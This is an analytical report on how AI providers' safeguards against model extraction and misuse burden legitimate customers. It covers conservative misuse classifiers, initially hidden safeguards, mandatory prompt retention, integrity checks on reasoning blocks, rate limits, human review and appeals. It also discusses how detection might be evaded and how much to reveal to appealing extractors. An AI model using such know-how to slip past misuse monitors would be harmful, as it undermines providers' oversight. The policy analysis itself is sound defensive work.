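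A weaker answer can be worse for a user than a delay. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes automated checks for offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. Anthropic deliberately made these checks conservative and accepts that they sometimes flag harmless technical work. Customers can have blocked biology and cybersecurity requests sent to Opus 4.8, but then they don't get the model they chose.

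Some customers initially had no way to know they were getting less help. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 had hidden safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models. After complaints, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and made these safeguards visible. It also warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. This case shows the problem with silent alteration, because researchers could have blamed the model's ability, or their own instructions, for a restriction they couldn't see.

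Identity checks also burden some users more than others. After the extraction campaigns of February 2026, Anthropic introduced stronger verification for educational, research and startup accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Students and new companies often have the least paperwork to prove who they are. An established company can send its registration documents in minutes, while a student may have to submit a passport scan to use a tool that a course requires.

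### Stored queries

When Anthropic released its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, in June 2026, it required customers to let it store their prompts and the models' answers for at least 30 days, even if they used the models through another company's cloud. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic's explanation that some misuse appears only in patterns across many requests. The same reasoning applies to extraction.

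Many hospitals, banks and law firms can't easily let a provider store their prompts and answers, and some had zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores neither. Those customers had to keep using older models or turn storage on. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a workspace* explains that requests to the newer models return an error if storage is off.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic softened the rule less than three months after the launch, under pressure from business customers. Its new programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets companies with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Release notes* say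 that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, still require 30-day retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

Records on a customer's own servers give the provider weaker evidence, because a dishonest customer could delete or alter them. The arrangement is therefore better suited to companies the provider already knows than to new accounts.

### Software that edits earlier messages

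Anthropic's check on encrypted reasoning blocks, which ties each block to the conversation that produced it, affects programs that have nothing to do with extraction. Anthropic lists several common habits that now make the check fail, along with replacements:

| What the program does | Why developers do it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the opening instructions for each request | To update the time or the remaining budget | Add a new message at the end |
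| Adds a reminder and deletes it on the next request | To stop reminders piling up | Use a reminder that the API clears itself |
| Changes the list of tools partway through | To withdraw a dangerous tool | List every tool at the start and switch them on or off later |
| Summarises old messages but keeps recent reasoning | To save space | Let the API summarise, or remove the reasoning too |
| Links to a page that always has the latest screenshot | To show the model current information | Upload each image as a separate file |

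When a failed check returns an error, sending the same request again doesn't help. If the developer has chosen to drop blocks instead, the API drops the affected block and all later ones, and the model may have to redo some of that reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens the model writes, so it recommends dropping blocks only as a temporary measure.

OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to models at many providers, warns that some providers of Fable 5.1 already return these errors and that others could start at any time. A working program may therefore start failing with no change to its code.

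The work can make developers' requests faster and cheaper, because the API can reuse more of its previous computation if the earlier part of a conversation never changes. Programs that summarise a whole conversation into one message and start afresh need no changes. Anthropic has not published how many developers had to rewrite their software, or how long it took.

### Lowering the cost

The operator can start with a mild response and escalate only as evidence builds. Suppose the gate limits all 3,997 accounts that MMD flagged to 100 queries a day for three days. Most honest customers with light use won't notice, but the 1,000 extractors can still collect up to 300,000 answers between them. At ten minutes per account, checking all the flagged accounts in those three days takes 666 hours, or about 28 reviewers working eight hours a day.

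OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a seven-day restriction for suspected cyber misuse. Customers can appeal before it ends. If a business attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can cut off a single user after warnings and human review. Without these identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. In the earlier example of a reseller with 5,000 users, identifiers would let 4,999 of them keep access. But an extractor who runs the reseller can invent new identifiers, so the provider still needs a limit on the whole organisation.

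Human review removes many false alarms, but not always enough to justify a ban. If reviewers clear 90% of the honest accounts and mistakenly clear 5% of the extractors, 300 honest accounts and 950 extractors remain flagged. That is about 3 extractors for each honest account, below the 5 to 1 ratio that a ban requires under the assumptions above. Asking the customer for an explanation would supply evidence that the detector doesn't have. Review also reduces privacy, because an employee may read confidential queries, including those of innocent customers.

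Verified access lets people with unusual but legitimate work avoid some blocks. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describe programmes for security professionals. Anthropic's programme gives approved users filters that block less, though some still have permitted work refused. Two of its tiers are for organisations only, with limits of 75 and 25 approved users. The limits protect against wide sharing, but a large security company may not be able to cover all its staff.

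An attacker who steals or rents a verified account also gets the weaker filters, so the provider has to keep monitoring verified accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that verification won't suit everyone, and plans to replace most account-level cyber checks with checks on individual requests. Customers would then not lose access to a model over a few suspicious queries. Checking individual requests would not work for most extraction, which a detector can recognise only from many queries together.

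A similar programme for model evaluators would be harder to design. They could register their tests in advance, but a provider that knows which accounts belong to evaluators could give them better service than ordinary customers, which would make the results less trustworthy. Registered evaluators would also have permission to collect graded answers in bulk, which is what some extractors want.

A provider could set a higher rate limit for addresses that many people share. Giotsas and Fayed built a classifier that distinguishes shared addresses from private addresses and commercial proxies with 98% accuracy. An extractor behind a shared address would also benefit from the higher limit, so the provider would need to rely more on payment details and other evidence for those addresses.

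Appeals correct mistakes only after the customer has lost service, so speed matters. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* says replies are taking longer than normal. Anthropic does let banned users export at least some of their data, which makes a wrongful ban less damaging. Slow appeals also raise the cost of a false alarm in the threshold rule. If a ban costs a company $5,000 a day, the odds required to justify it rise from 5 when the reply comes within a day to 50 when it takes ten days.

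Extractors can also appeal, and a detailed explanation would help them avoid detection next time. The provider could name the general kind of evidence, such as a payment method shared with a banned account, without revealing the exact signals or thresholds. An honest company could then explain why it shares a card with another business. Someone running 20,000 fraudulent accounts would have to invent a convincing explanation for each.
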